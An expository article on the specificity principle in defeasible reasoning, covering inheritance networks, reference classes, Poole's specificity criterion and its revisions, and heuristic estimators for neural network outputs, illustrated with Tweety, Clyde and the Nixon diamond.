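# Specificity, reference classes and choosing among conflicting defaults

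## What it means for defaults, statistics and estimates to conflict

Specificity is a principle for settling conflicts between conclusions that usually, but not always, hold. When two rules of thumb, two statistics or two rough calculations give different answers about the same case, the principle is to prefer the answer based on more specific information. Logicians and philosophers of probability have worked on such conflicts for decades, and researchers who estimate the behaviour of neural networks now face a similar one.

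- Tweety is a bird, and birds fly. Tweety is also a penguin, and penguins do not fly.
- A woman of sixty asks her doctor how likely she is to die in the next ten years. Suppose that 4% of women of her age die within ten years, and that 10% of women of her age with diabetes do (both figures are invented). She has diabetes.
- A tiny neural network takes in one random number from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit outputs the number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Another unit does the same after flipping the number's sign. The network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. One analyst wants the network's average output, treats the two units as unrelated, and gets 0.33. A colleague notices that the two units are never active together, allows for it, and gets 0.40.

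Most people immediately favor the penguin rule, the diabetes figure and the colleague. It is harder to say why they are right, and whether the same reason applies in all three cases.

### Defaults and defeasible arguments

"Birds fly" is a default, a rule that holds normally but allows exceptions. "Penguins are birds" is a strict rule, which allows none. A defeasible argument is a chain of rules, including at least one default, whose conclusion a reasoner may have to withdraw after learning more. An example is "Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, birds fly, so Tweety flies", which can go wrong at the default, "birds fly".

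In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, an argument is defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises could be true and its conclusion false. The entry traces the subject to Aristotle, who distinguished scientific deduction from reasoning about matters that hold only "for the most part". Deductive logic has a property called monotony, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after someone adds more. Defeasible reasoning lacks this property. For example, "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies", but not once we add that Tweety is a penguin.

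A default is also a different kind of premise from a statistic. Asher and Pelletier, whose work the same entry discusses, argue that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird flightless. The rule describes what is normal for birds, so counting birds does not directly settle whether it is true.

### Reference classes and direct inference

A reference class is a set of cases whose observed frequency a reasoner uses to set a probability for one member. Inferring the individual's probability from that frequency is called direct inference. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a population in which 3% of people had a heart attack over ten years. A doctor who knows only that a patient belongs to this population does best to use it as the reference class and infer that the patient's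 chance of a heart attack is 3%.

The step is as open to revision as the one about Tweety. Devanesan points out that if the world is deterministic, each person in the population may have had a probability of 0 or 1 all along, with 3% of them at 1. The 3% figure would then be a fair summary of what the doctor knows, but it might not describe the patient. She may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of these facts would place her in another class with a different rate.

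### Heuristic arguments and estimators

Mathematical quantities are not random in this sense, since the number of primes below a million is fixed. But many are too hard to calculate or to bound with a proof, so mathematicians estimate them. Their main tool is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate it with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate directly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, so one presumes that the two events are independent and multiplies their probabilities to get 1/(ln N)². This predicts about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N.

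Noticing a connection between x and x + 2 improves the estimate. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is such a prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A connection can also show that an estimate is completely wrong. Multiplying the probabilities for x and x + 1 predicts just as many prime pairs, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

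Reasoning of this sort, written out formally, is called a heuristic argument. It supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it. The two calculations about the tiny network are also heuristic arguments. Each unit's output has a variance of about 0.34. If the units were unrelated, the difference between their outputs would have a variance of 0.68, and a bell curve with that variance, centred on 0, averages 0.33 once its negative values are replaced with 0. But whenever one unit is active the other outputs 0, so the outputs tend to move in opposite directions. This adds 0.32 to the variance of the difference, bringing it to 1.00 and the average to 0.40. Here 0.40 is correct to two decimals, because the difference between the two outputs is just the input.

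Christiano, Neyman and Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, ask what kind of program could weigh such arguments, and they call it a heuristic estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) write G(Y | Π) for the estimator's value for a quantity Y given a set Π of heuristic arguments. They treat Π as a state of knowledge, a formal description of all the facts that went into the estimate.

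Their running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments about particular digits, each of the twenty digits is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it counts as 4.5 and the estimate G(Y | ∅) is 90. Given a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. With a proof for every digit, it reaches the true value, 78.

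An estimator that does this for arbitrary quantities and arguments is still hypothetical. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a reasonable one should have and know of no estimator that has them all. Working procedures do exist for particular families of problems. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their method tracks statistics of the units layer by layer, tracking more of them for a finer estimate.

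### Why a conflict needs a rule

A reasoner using standard logic cannot simply accept both conclusions, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose it accepts both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not fly. From "Tweety flies" it follows that either Tweety flies or the moon is made of cheese, since an "either–or" statement is true when at least one half is true. But Tweety does not fly, so the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps would prove any other sentence, so the reasoner's beliefs would no longer rule anything out.

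A more cautious reasoner can keep a contradiction from implying everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a method, due to Rescher and Manor, that takes the largest parts of the information that are free of contradiction and accepts what follows from every one of them. Suppose one keeper reports that Tweety flies and lives in the aviary, and another reports that Tweety does not fly and lives in the aviary. Each report is consistent, and both place Tweety in the aviary, so the reasoner can conclude that Tweety lives there. Whether Tweety flies stays open, so the method doesn't help somebody decide whether to put a roof on the enclosure.

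Probability has a similar constraint. The patient's chances of dying and surviving must add up to 1, so a doctor who took the first from one class (4%) and the second from the other (90%) would have a total of only 94%. An insurer who believed both figures would sell a policy that pays £100 on the patient's death for £4, buy an identical policy for £10, and lose £6 whether she lived or died. The doctor may give an interval instead of a single number, say 4% to 10%, but that is still one answer, and deriving that interval, rather than another, from the two frequencies requires a rule. As Devanesan puts it, in practice anyone who has to act needs some degree of belief to act on.

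A program that checks proofs needs only one proof of a claim, because a proof settles the question. Heuristic arguments aren't conclusive, so they can conflict. If Alice has a reason to think a claim true and Bob has a reason to think it false, Christiano, Neyman and Xu want the estimator to take both reasons into account and return a single best guess. Simply averaging the tiny network's two estimates, 0.33 and 0.40, would give 0.365, which is worse than one of them.

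### The specificity principle

The rest of the discussion examines the principle that when two defaults, arguments or statistics conflict, the one that rests on more specific information should be preferred. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the penguin rule takes precedence and Tweety does not fly. Women of sixty with diabetes are a subgroup of women of sixty, so the doctor says 10%. The colleague's calculation uses everything in the first analyst's plus one more observation, so the estimate is 0.40. Each field has its own technical form of the principle. Inheritance networks, which are diagrams of classes joined by defaults, use preemption, in which a path from a more specific class cancels another path. In probability theory, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

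The principle applies only when both conflicting conclusions are open to revision. If a visitor watches Tweety fly over the fence, that fact overrides the rule that penguins don't fly, however specific the rule is.

Specificity competes with other ways of choosing between defaults. A reasoner may prefer the default that came from the more reliable source. Lawyers let the higher-ranking law prevail over the lower (*lex superior*) or the later law over the earlier (*lex posterior*), and either principle can conflict with specificity. Default logic, which Ray Reiter published in 1980, has no form of specificity built in, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, so the penguin rule gets no priority there unless someone adds it. John Pollock, one of the founders of the modern theory of defeasible reasoning, rejected specificity as a general principle.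 He kept a restricted version for statistics: if most As are Bs, but most things that are both A and C are not Bs, then something known to be both A and C is probably not a B. He limited even this version to properties that support generalising from observed cases to new ones.

### Three relations under one name

"More specific" means something different for penguins, for patients and for calculations.

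In the Tweety example, the more specific class is a subclass. Every penguin is a bird, but not every bird is a penguin, which is an empirical fact about animals. Some systems of defaults require less than a true subclass. Logicians call specificity strong when every A is a B, and weak when As are only normally Bs. Quakers are typically pacifists, so under weak specificity a rule about Quakers overrides a rule about pacifists, even though some Quakers are not pacifists.

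Pollock's restricted version depends on one condition being stronger than another. "A woman of sixty with diabetes" contains "a woman of sixty" as a part, so we can tell without research that anyone who meets the longer description meets the shorter one. The class picked out by a stronger condition always lies within the original class, but it need not be smaller. If a hospital measures the blood pressure of every patient, then "patients whose blood pressure the hospital has measured" is a stronger condition than "patients" but describes exactly the same people. Conversely, a reasoner needs the zoological fact that penguins are birds to tell which of Tweety's two defaults is more specific, because "penguin" is not "bird" with a clause added.

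An estimate is more specific when it takes more arguments into account. Christiano and colleagues (2024) write Π′ ⊆ Π for a smaller set of arguments Π′ inside a larger set Π, so G(Y | Π) is a more specific estimate than G(Y | Π′). Y is one fixed number, so there is no population to narrow, only more reasoning to add. The containment runs in the opposite direction from that of reference classes, where the more specific class is the smaller set.

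Much of the difficulty in comparing these relations comes from applying a result about one of them to another. The frequency of deaths among women with diabetes is a fact about a group the patient belongs to. A longer calculation has no such fact to support it. In the example of the digits, the proof about √101 was correct and relevant, but it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true sum of 78. So a good reason to trust the narrower class may not be a reason to trust the more detailed calculation.

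The first question is why the more specific side should win, and whether the answer for penguins also works for patients and networks. The second is what to do when neither side is more specific. Suppose the woman of sixty also runs marathons, and that only 2% of women her age who do so die within ten years (again an invented figure). Some marathon runners do not have diabetes and most people with diabetes do not run marathons, so the two classes are incomparable, meaning neither contains the other. Sets of arguments can be incomparable too. Someone who has worked out only the digit for √101 estimates the sum at 90.5, and someone who has worked out only the digit for √102, which is 4, estimates it at 89.5. These estimates are easy to reconcile, because the two proofs concern separate terms and together give 90. The statistics for diabetes and marathon running cannot be combined so simply,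 and it is not obvious what a reasoner should do with them.

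## How inheritance networks let the more specific default win

AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wanted programs to draw everyday conclusions without anyone typing in every fact. A program given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, along with facts about penguins, birds and animals, should be able to work out most of what there is to know about Tweety. Researchers stored such facts in inheritance networks. Because the facts had exceptions, the programs needed an exact rule for handling exceptions.

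An inheritance network consists of nodes joined by links. A node stands for an individual, such as Tweety, or a class, such as birds. An is-a link from penguins to birds means that penguins are normally birds, and an is-not-a link from penguins to fliers means that penguins normally don't fly. Properties count as classes too, so "birds fly" becomes an is-a link from birds to fliers. Eklund (1994), in *Research developments in multiple inheritance with exceptions*, lists several readings of "normally". Some researchers read a link as a claim about frequencies, and others as a convention about what to assume when nothing else is known. Some networks also have strict links, but most of the examples below need only defaults.

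A path is a chain of links from one node to another, and each path is a possible argument. An is-not-a link can only come last in a path, because nothing about Tweety follows from "Tweety is not a fish, and fish swim". The penguin example needs four links:

- Tweety is a penguin.
- Penguins are birds.
- Birds are fliers.
- Penguins are not fliers.

Two paths lead from Tweety to flier. The path Tweety → penguin → bird → flier supports the conclusion that Tweety flies. The path Tweety → penguin ↛ flier, where the crossed arrow is the is-not-a link, supports the conclusion that Tweety does not fly.

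### Why the shortest path sometimes gives the wrong answer

Most early programs chose the path with the fewest links. This works for Tweety, since the path through "penguins are not fliers" has two links and the path through birds has three. It also seems sensible, because the classes closest to an individual tend to be the most specific.

Choosing the conclusion with the shortest path can fail when a network contains a redundant fact. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason illustrate this in *A Clash of Intuitions* with Clyde, a royal elephant. Royal elephants are elephants, and elephants are grey, but royal elephants are not grey. The shortest path initially gives the right answer, because Clyde → royal elephant ↛ grey has two links and Clyde → royal elephant → elephant → grey has three. Adding "Clyde is an elephant" is redundant, since it follows from his being a royal elephant, but it creates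 another two-link path, Clyde → elephant → grey. The two answers now tie, so a shortest-path program either picks one arbitrarily or reports that Clyde both is and is not grey.

A finer division of the classes can turn the tie into a mistake. Suppose the network's builder adds a class for the king's mounts, which are royal elephants, and enters Clyde there. The path to "not grey" now has three links, while the shortcut through elephants still has two, so the program wrongly concludes that Clyde is grey. The length of a path depends on how finely the builder divided the classes and how many obvious facts they wrote down, and neither has anything to do with Clyde's colour.

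Vogel and Popowich call the missing property stability in *A Parametric Definition for a Family of Inheritance Reasoners*. A method is stable if adding its own conclusions to the network as new links does not change any of its conclusions. The shortest-path rule is unstable because adding its conclusion "Clyde is an elephant" as a link changes what it concludes.

### Inferential distance

David Touretzky's replacement, developed in the 1980s, is called inferential distance. Under this rule, royal elephants are nearer to Clyde than elephants are because a path from Clyde to elephants runs through royal elephants. Despite the name, the rule doesn't involve counting anything. Etherington's *More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions* gives a simplified version for cases where an individual could inherit a property from class B and its opposite from class C.

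- If C is a kind of B but B is not a kind of C, the individual takes its property from C.
- If B is a kind of C but C is not a kind of B, it takes its property from B.
- Otherwise, the rule gives no answer.

In the Clyde example, B is the class of elephants and C is the class of royal elephants. Royal elephants are elephants, but elephants are not normally royal elephants, so Clyde is not grey. The redundant link and the extra class of king's mounts make no difference, because neither affects the relation between the two classes.

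The rule also handles exceptions to exceptions. In another of Etherington's examples, molluscs normally have shells. Cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) are molluscs that normally don't, and nautili are cephalopods that do. Fred is a nautilus. The nautilus default overrides the cephalopod default, which overrides the mollusc default, so we conclude that Fred has a shell. If we knew only that he was a cephalopod, we would conclude that he had none.

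The subclass should win because, as Touretzky and colleagues point out, claims about subclasses can take account of exceptional cases. Whoever wrote that royal elephants are not grey presumably knew that they were elephants and that elephants are grey, and would have had no reason to write it down except to override the general rule. Whoever wrote that elephants are grey need not have thought about royal elephants at all. This is a good reason to trust the more specific default, but it assumes that the people who built the network recorded the exceptions they knew of.

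Inferential distance has another advantage over general-purpose systems such as Reiter's default logic, which gives the penguin rule no priority. Dung and Son (2001), in *An argument-based approach to reasoning with specificity*, show that translating the Tweety network directly into default logic produces two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which Tweety flies and one in which he doesn't. We can fix this by rewriting the rule about birds as "birds fly, provided that we can consistently assume they are not penguins", but then the rule needs another clause for ostriches and for every other exception. With inferential distance, the rules don't need rewriting because the network determines their priority.

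Etherington also proved that the facts inferential distance gives about individuals all belong to one of the acceptable sets of conclusions in the corresponding default logic. So inferential distance never combines conclusions from a set in which Tweety flies with conclusions from a set in which he doesn't. Touretzky also allowed links that block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one, and Etherington's proof doesn't cover these.

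### On-path and off-path preemption

For Clyde, the path through royal elephants preempts, or cancels, the path through elephants. Researchers agree about this case but disagree about how far preemption should extend.

Suppose Clyde is also an African elephant. African elephants are elephants, and the network has no separate information about their colour. This adds the path Clyde → African elephant → elephant → grey. Should "royal elephants are not grey" cancel this path as well?

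In Touretzky's original version, on-path preemption, the more specific class can cancel a path only if it lies on that path, and royal elephants don't lie on the path through African elephants. The path using the redundant link from Clyde to elephants could be cancelled because that link was only a shortcut for the route through royal elephants. With the new path, nothing cancels either conclusion, so Clyde's colour is ambiguous.

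Erik Sandewall objected in 1986 that on-path preemption was too strict, because Clyde is obviously not grey. African elephants are grey only because elephants are, and royal elephants are an exception to that rule. Off-path preemption follows this reasoning. If Clyde has some path through royal elephants to elephants, the default about royal elephants cancels the default about elephants for him, even if other paths also make him an elephant.

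Touretzky and colleagues replied with a network of the same shape. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are both typically men, and men typically drink beer, but chaplains typically don't. Under off-path preemption, George doesn't drink beer. Touretzky and colleagues are less sure here. Marines and chaplains are very different, and both differ from the typical man, so it is hard to predict which habits George has picked up from which group. If marines drink beer far more reliably than chaplains abstain from it, the better guess is that George drinks beer.

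Al-Asady and Narayanan, whose answer Vogel and Popowich report, defend off-path preemption. They argue that what we know about George as a man is more general than what we know about him as a chaplain, so the argument about marines contradicts the principle that specific information should win. Stein (1991), in *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance Hierarchies*, objects to putting new names on the same diagram and consulting one's intuitions, which she regards as "proof-by-example". In her comparison, off-path preemption overrides a general default whenever some more specific class allows it, while on-path preemption keeps the general default possible as long as the individual also belongs to a subclass that is normal in that respect. Under on-path preemption, for example, a penguin that is also a tree-dwelling bird might fly.

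Any method that looks only at the shape of a network has to treat Clyde and George alike. If we think their cases differ, we must be using knowledge that is not in the diagram. We assume that African elephants have no special colour of their own, but we suspect that marines do have a particular tendency to drink beer. Touretzky and colleagues suggest that one could record this tendency as a direct link from marines to beer drinkers. The link adds evidence about George, even though marines already inherit beer drinking from men. George then belongs to two classes with opposite defaults of their own. Neither class contains the other, so even off-path preemption gives no answer.

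So the chaplain example is a weak objection to off-path preemption, but it shows that the method depends on the network being complete. *Defeasible Inheritance with Doubt Index and its Axiomatic Characterization* (Sandewall, 2010) makes this a general principle. If a network leaves out important information about exceptions, no method of inference can make up for it, and the remedy is to add the information.

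### The Nixon diamond

Even in a complete network, two defaults can conflict without either being more specific. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In a diagram with Nixon at the bottom and pacifists at the top, the links form a diamond. Neither class is a subclass of the other, so inferential distance doesn't favour either conclusion.

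There are two common ways to respond. A credulous reasoner draws as many conclusions as possible and puts conflicting ones in separate sets, called extensions. The diamond has two, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Both reasoners first resolve the conflicts that specificity can settle, so there is no extension in which Clyde is grey.

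A credulous reasoner treats the extensions as different ways the world might be, without believing them all at once, and uses them to work out what depends on what. In Stein's example, the platypus has fur, which suggests that it is a mammal, but lays eggs, which suggests that it isn't. A credulous reasoner can't tell whether platypuses are mammals, but since mammals produce milk, it can tell that if platypuses are mammals, they produce milk. Somebody who has to act, however, needs a single answer. According to Sandewall (2010), a credulous system can either pick an extension for reasons outside the logic or keep only what its extensions have in common. Numerical methods for such cases belong to the theory of reference classes.

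A sceptical reasoner has one set of conclusions from the start, but it isn't obvious how it should treat arguments that depend on a question it has left open. Touretzky and colleagues extend the example by adding that pacifists are typically anti-military, that Nixon is also a football fan, and that football fans are typically not anti-military. Under the sceptical method that Horty, Thomason and Touretzky published in 1987, the reasoner reaches no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, so the argument from pacifism to being anti-military stops there. The football argument is then unopposed, so the reasoner concludes that Nixon is not anti-military.

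Many people find this too confident. Nixon might be a pacifist, which would give him a reason to be anti-military, so the question ought to stay open. Researchers call the 1987 approach ambiguity blocking and the more cautious one ambiguity propagating. Stein shows that when several such conflicts follow one another in a longer network, an ambiguity-blocking reasoner can be undecided at one, confident at the next, and undecided again at the one after. Its confidence then depends on whether the number of earlier conflicts is odd or even, which is hard to defend as a reason for belief.

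### What all the credulous answers share

A natural way to define careful reasoning is to accept exactly the conclusions that appear in every extension, which Stein calls ideally skeptical inheritance. Ambiguity blocking doesn't achieve this, because it concludes that Nixon is not anti-military even though he is in one extension. Ambiguity propagation comes closer, since it accepts only conclusions that appear in every extension, but it can miss some of them.

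Extensions of an inheritance network can agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about why it holds. Suppose that Quakers are typically doves, Republicans are typically hawks, nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and doves and hawks are both typically interested in politics. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. He is interested in politics in both extensions, in one because he is a dove and in the other because he is a hawk. No path from Nixon to this conclusion appears in both extensions. Schlechta and Makinson (1992) call such a result a floating conclusion in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*.

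Stein uses a similar example about grape vines to prove that no path-based method can capture all the shared conclusions and nothing else. A path-based method accepts a conclusion only if it accepts some path that leads to it. To conclude that Nixon is interested in politics, it would have to accept the path through doves or the path through hawks, and each of these is missing from one of the extensions. If it rejects both, it loses a conclusion that every extension supports. The argument does not involve specificity, so a better definition of preemption wouldn't help.

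One might hope to get around this with a method that does more than accept or reject each path. Schlechta and Makinson discuss a third label, for rejected paths that can still block other paths. This deals with the football example, since the rejected argument from pacifism would still count against the conclusion that Nixon is not anti-military. Perhaps a fourth or fifth label would deal with floating conclusions.

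In *Directly Sceptical Inheritance Cannot Capture the Intersection of Extensions* (1993), Karl Schlechta proved a limit on "direct" methods, which label the paths without first constructing the extensions. As Schlechta and Makinson state it, any direct method that has a fixed, finite number of labels and meets a weak technical condition will fail to match the shared conclusions of the extensions. They explain that the method would have to record which side of which diamond each path came from. A network can contain any number of diamonds, so a fixed number of labels will eventually be too few.

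The shared conclusions can still be computed despite the theorem. Stein's own method gives each class a logical formula listing the choices under which the individual belongs to it, then checks whether the formula holds for every choice. With her definition of an extension, the running time grows no faster than the fifth power of the size of the network. Schlechta and Makinson cite proofs that the task is NP-hard under other definitions, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network under those definitions.

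Whether a careful reasoner should accept floating conclusions is also debatable. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, argues that we shouldn't identify sceptical conclusions with whatever every extension supports. Suppose one informant says the missing money is in the cellar, and another says it is in the attic. Both imply that the money is in the house, but each contradicts the other's only evidence, so a listener might reasonably decide that neither knows anything about it. But if we are sure that one of the two is right and just can't tell which, then the money is in the house. So whether to accept a floating conclusion depends on whether the extensions cover all the serious possibilities, and we can't tell that from the diagram alone.

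### Priorities that depend on the case

So far, one default has overridden another because of how their classes are related. It is tempting to work out these priorities once, write them down as a list, and apply the list to every individual. Dung and Son argue that this gives wrong answers, because a default can be more specific than another for some individuals and not for others. They use these four statements:

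- Students are normally not married.
- Adults are normally married.
- Students are normally young adults.
- Young adults are adults (a strict rule).

Adults are normally married, but students normally are not. Students are normally young adults, and young adults are adults, so the default about students is more specific and takes precedence. A student who is a young adult is therefore probably not married.

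Suppose a student is an adult but not a young adult. In this network, students are linked to adults only through young adults, so Dung and Son conclude that the student rule is no longer more specific than the adult rule for this student, and that a reasoner should infer neither that the student is married nor that the student is unmarried. The existing methods for inheritance networks give the same result. But a fixed list of priorities that ranks the student rule above the adult rule to handle young students also applies that ranking to this student, which leads to the conclusion that the student is unmarried.

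They define "more specific" relative to a set K of other defaults. Default A is more specific than default B with respect to K if their conclusions contradict each other and B's condition can be derived from A's, using the strict rules and the defaults in K, without leading to a contradiction. For Tweety, K is empty because penguins are birds without exception, so the penguin rule always beats the bird rule. For the student, K contains "students are normally young adults", so the student rule takes priority only where that default applies.

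Strong and weak specificity therefore need different treatment. If one class is strictly a subclass of another, the priority holds for every member, so a fixed list of priorities is safe. If it is only normally contained in the other, the priority is itself a defeasible conclusion, and a reasoner may have to withdraw it along with the default that supported it.

The older student is a less decisive example than it looks, because the network records that students are normally unmarried but not why. If students rarely marry because they are young, the rule gives little reason to think a student of fifty is unmarried, but if they rarely marry because they have no money, it could apply to older students just as well. The example still shows that a fixed list can't give the same answers as the standard inheritance methods. Dung and Son's alternative compares arguments, so the next question is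 when one whole argument is more specific than another.

### Checking the intuitions

Vogel and Popowich note that researchers defend particular methods by appealing to their own intuitions about which conclusions are plausible. Hewson and Vogel instead looked for psychological evidence that could decide between methods, and Vogel and Popowich define a reasoner consistent with that evidence. Such evidence matters if the aim is to model how people reason, but it is less clear that it shows which answers are correct, since people might share a mistake.

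Sandewall (2010) instead gives the links a meaning that one can check by counting. He complains that researchers had always justified the intended conclusions with examples. He defines an is-a link from one class to another to mean that at least a certain proportion of the first class belongs to the second. Each link has a doubt index, a multiple of the negative logarithm of that proportion, so the indices add up along a path while the proportions multiply. If each link holds for 90% of cases, a path of six links still gives 53%, but a path of seven gives 48%. A limit on the total index can rule out paths that are too long to trust, even when no other path conflicts with them.

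Multiplying the proportions is valid only if the smaller class is spread evenly through the larger one, and Sandewall gives an example where it isn't. Most doves are grey, and most of the birds in a park are doves, but about half of the park's birds are white and half are grey. A reasoner who follows the path from park birds to doves to grey birds would wrongly conclude that the park's birds are normally grey, when the more specific information is that no colour is normal there. A network with only is-a and is-not-a links can't express this, because it can block the conclusion "grey" only by asserting something that conflicts with it. Sandewall therefore adds a separate statement, a defeater, which blocks the path from park birds to grey birds without supporting the opposite conclusion.

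## Comparing whole arguments by specificity

In an inheritance network, every default starts from a single class, so a reasoner can look for the more specific of two defaults by checking whether one class lies inside the other. But everyday arguments often start from several facts. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2015), in *A series of revisions of David Poole's specificity*, imagine staying with grandparents and hearing somebody come into the house noisily. Somebody who comes in is normally grandma, but somebody who comes in noisily is normally grandpa. Grandma is lovely and grandpa is not, so one argument concludes that the person is lovely and another that they are not.

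Most people would bet on grandpa. The argument for grandpa needs two facts, that somebody is coming in and that they are noisy, while the argument for grandma needs only one of them. To apply this idea to longer arguments, we need a definition that works for any combination of facts and rules.

### Poole's criterion

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, separates background rules, such as "penguins are birds", which hold in every situation we might consider, from the facts of the case, such as "Tweety is a penguin", which could have been different. To compare two arguments, we keep the background rules and vary the facts. An argument is more specific than its rival if every set of facts that would trigger it would also trigger the rival, but not the reverse.

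In symbols, let N be the background rules, and write an argument as ⟨D, g⟩, where D is the set of defaults it uses and g is its conclusion. A set of possible facts H sets off the argument if g follows from H, D and N together, written H ∪ D ∪ N ⊢ g. Then ⟨D₁, g₁⟩ is at least as specific as ⟨D₂, g₂⟩ if this holds for every H:

- If H ∪ D₁ ∪ N ⊢ g₁ and H ∪ D₂ ∪ N ⊬ g₁, then H ∪ D₂ ∪ N ⊢ g₂.

It is strictly more specific if the same does not hold with the two arguments swapped.

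For Tweety, D₁ contains "penguins don't fly" and D₂ contains "birds fly". Being a penguin sets off both arguments, because penguins are birds, but being a bird sets off only the argument that he flies. So the argument that he doesn't fly is strictly more specific.

The clause H ∪ D₂ ∪ N ⊬ g₁ excludes facts that establish g₁ without D₁. For example, "Tweety does not fly" trivially implies itself. Without the clause, this fact would count as activating the penguin argument but not the bird argument, so the penguin argument would fail the test.

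The grandparents example works the same way. "Somebody is coming in noisily" sets off both arguments, while "somebody is coming in" sets off only the argument for grandma, so the argument for grandpa is strictly more specific. The extra condition makes an argument more specific only if the other condition doesn't already imply it. If the front door squeaked so badly that nobody could come in quietly, and we recorded this as a strict rule, then "somebody is coming in" would set off both arguments and they would tie.

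Poole's criterion also handles links that are themselves defaults. In another of his examples, university students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students are typically unemployed. If we know only that Fred is a student, both the argument that he is employed and the argument that he is unemployed apply. If we know only that he is an adult, just the argument that he is employed applies. The criterion therefore prefers the other argument, and we conclude that Fred is unemployed. When somebody is both a Quaker and a Republican, each fact alone makes only its own argument about pacifism apply, so the criterion prefers neither.

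The criterion depends on what follows from the rules, not on the number of steps, so adding a redundant link doesn't affect it. But it assumes that people who write a rule in only one direction mean a proper subclass. "Penguins are birds" leaves open whether some birds are not penguins, and if every bird were a penguin, the penguin rule would be no more specific than the bird rule. Wirth and Stolzenburg suggest making the assumption a convention, so that anyone who means that two conditions are equivalent should write a rule in each direction.

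### Argument, defeat and activation sets

Comparing two arguments is not enough to decide what to believe, because a third may defeat the more specific one. In the example of Fred's shell, the cephalopod default defeats the mollusc default but loses to the nautilus default.

Simari and Loui (1989), in *A Mathematical Treatment of Defeasible Reasoning and its Implementation*, combined Poole's criterion with John Pollock's theory of warrant, which determines what we may believe after considering the objections to an argument, the objections to those objections, and so on. Specificity decides whether an objection succeeds. The cephalopod argument defeats the mollusc argument, but the nautilus argument defeats the cephalopod argument, so we conclude that Fred has a shell. They proved that the process of finding justified conclusions always ends. To make the system practical, they restricted the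 facts and strict rules to Horn clauses, which are if–then rules with a single conclusion and no "or" among their conditions, and the defaults in a similar way.

Poole's definition seems to require checking every conceivable set of facts, which a program cannot do. In 2003 Stolzenburg, García, Chesñevar and Simari studied how to compute the specificity relation from activation sets. An activation set for an argument is a set of statements that activates it, and the program uses only statements that it can derive from its facts and rules, including its defaults. It checks whether each activation set of one argument also activates the other. It needs to check only the minimal sets, because adding statements to an activation set gives another activation set.

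This can still take a long time. The number of sets doubles with every extra statement, so 20 statements give more than a million sets. The program may also have to consider defaults that neither argument uses, because these can make new statements derivable, which can form new activation sets.

### Why Poole's relation is not transitive

A useful preference should be transitive, meaning that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Researchers generally assumed that specificity was transitive, and Simari and Loui stated this as a lemma in 1992. In *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, Wirth and Stolzenburg (2014) showed that Poole's relation is not transitive, and neither are the versions used by Simari and Loui and by Stolzenburg and colleagues.

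Their counterexample involves three facts (alcohol, a blessing and thirst) and an intermediate condition e, which has no everyday meaning. It has five rules.

- Alcohol normally leads to vodka.
- Alcohol and a blessing normally lead to wine.
- Alcohol, a blessing and thirst normally lead to e.
- e normally leads to beer.
- e always leads to wine.

There is an argument for each drink, and we can compare them in pairs.

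- **Beer and wine.** The minimal activation sets for beer are {alcohol, blessing, thirst} and {e}, and both also set off the argument for wine. But {alcohol, blessing} sets off only wine, so beer is more specific than wine.
- **Wine and vodka.** {alcohol, blessing} sets off both arguments, and {alcohol} sets off only vodka. The set {e} also leads to wine, but the definition excludes it, because e implies wine without any defaults. So wine is more specific than vodka.
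- **Beer and vodka.** {e} sets off beer but not vodka. The definition does not exclude it here, because e implies beer only by default. So beer is not more specific than vodka.

The relation is not transitive because {e} counts when we compare beer with vodka but not when we compare wine with vodka.

Suppose a host can serve only one drink and compares the arguments for beer, wine and vodka two at a time, keeping the more specific one. If the host starts with wine and vodka, wine beats vodka and then beer beats wine, so the host serves beer. If the host starts with beer and vodka, the comparison gives no answer. The choice should not depend on the order in which the host compares the arguments.

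The example is less worrying for systems that accept only consistent arguments. If the drinks exclude one another, the argument for beer contradicts itself, because it relies on e, and e guarantees wine. Such a system would discard the argument before comparing it with others. Wirth and Stolzenburg see no reason to require consistency, since contradictory arguments often come up in practice.

### A transitive replacement

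Wirth and Stolzenburg's own relation, which they call CP1, builds activation sets only from statements that follow from the facts by strict rules. The condition e follows only by default, so CP1 never considers it. This also lets them drop the clause that caused the trouble. Under CP1, an argument is at least as specific as its rival in either of two cases:

- Its conclusion follows from the facts and strict rules alone.
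- The rival's conclusion does not follow in that way, and every activation set for the argument is also an activation set for the rival.

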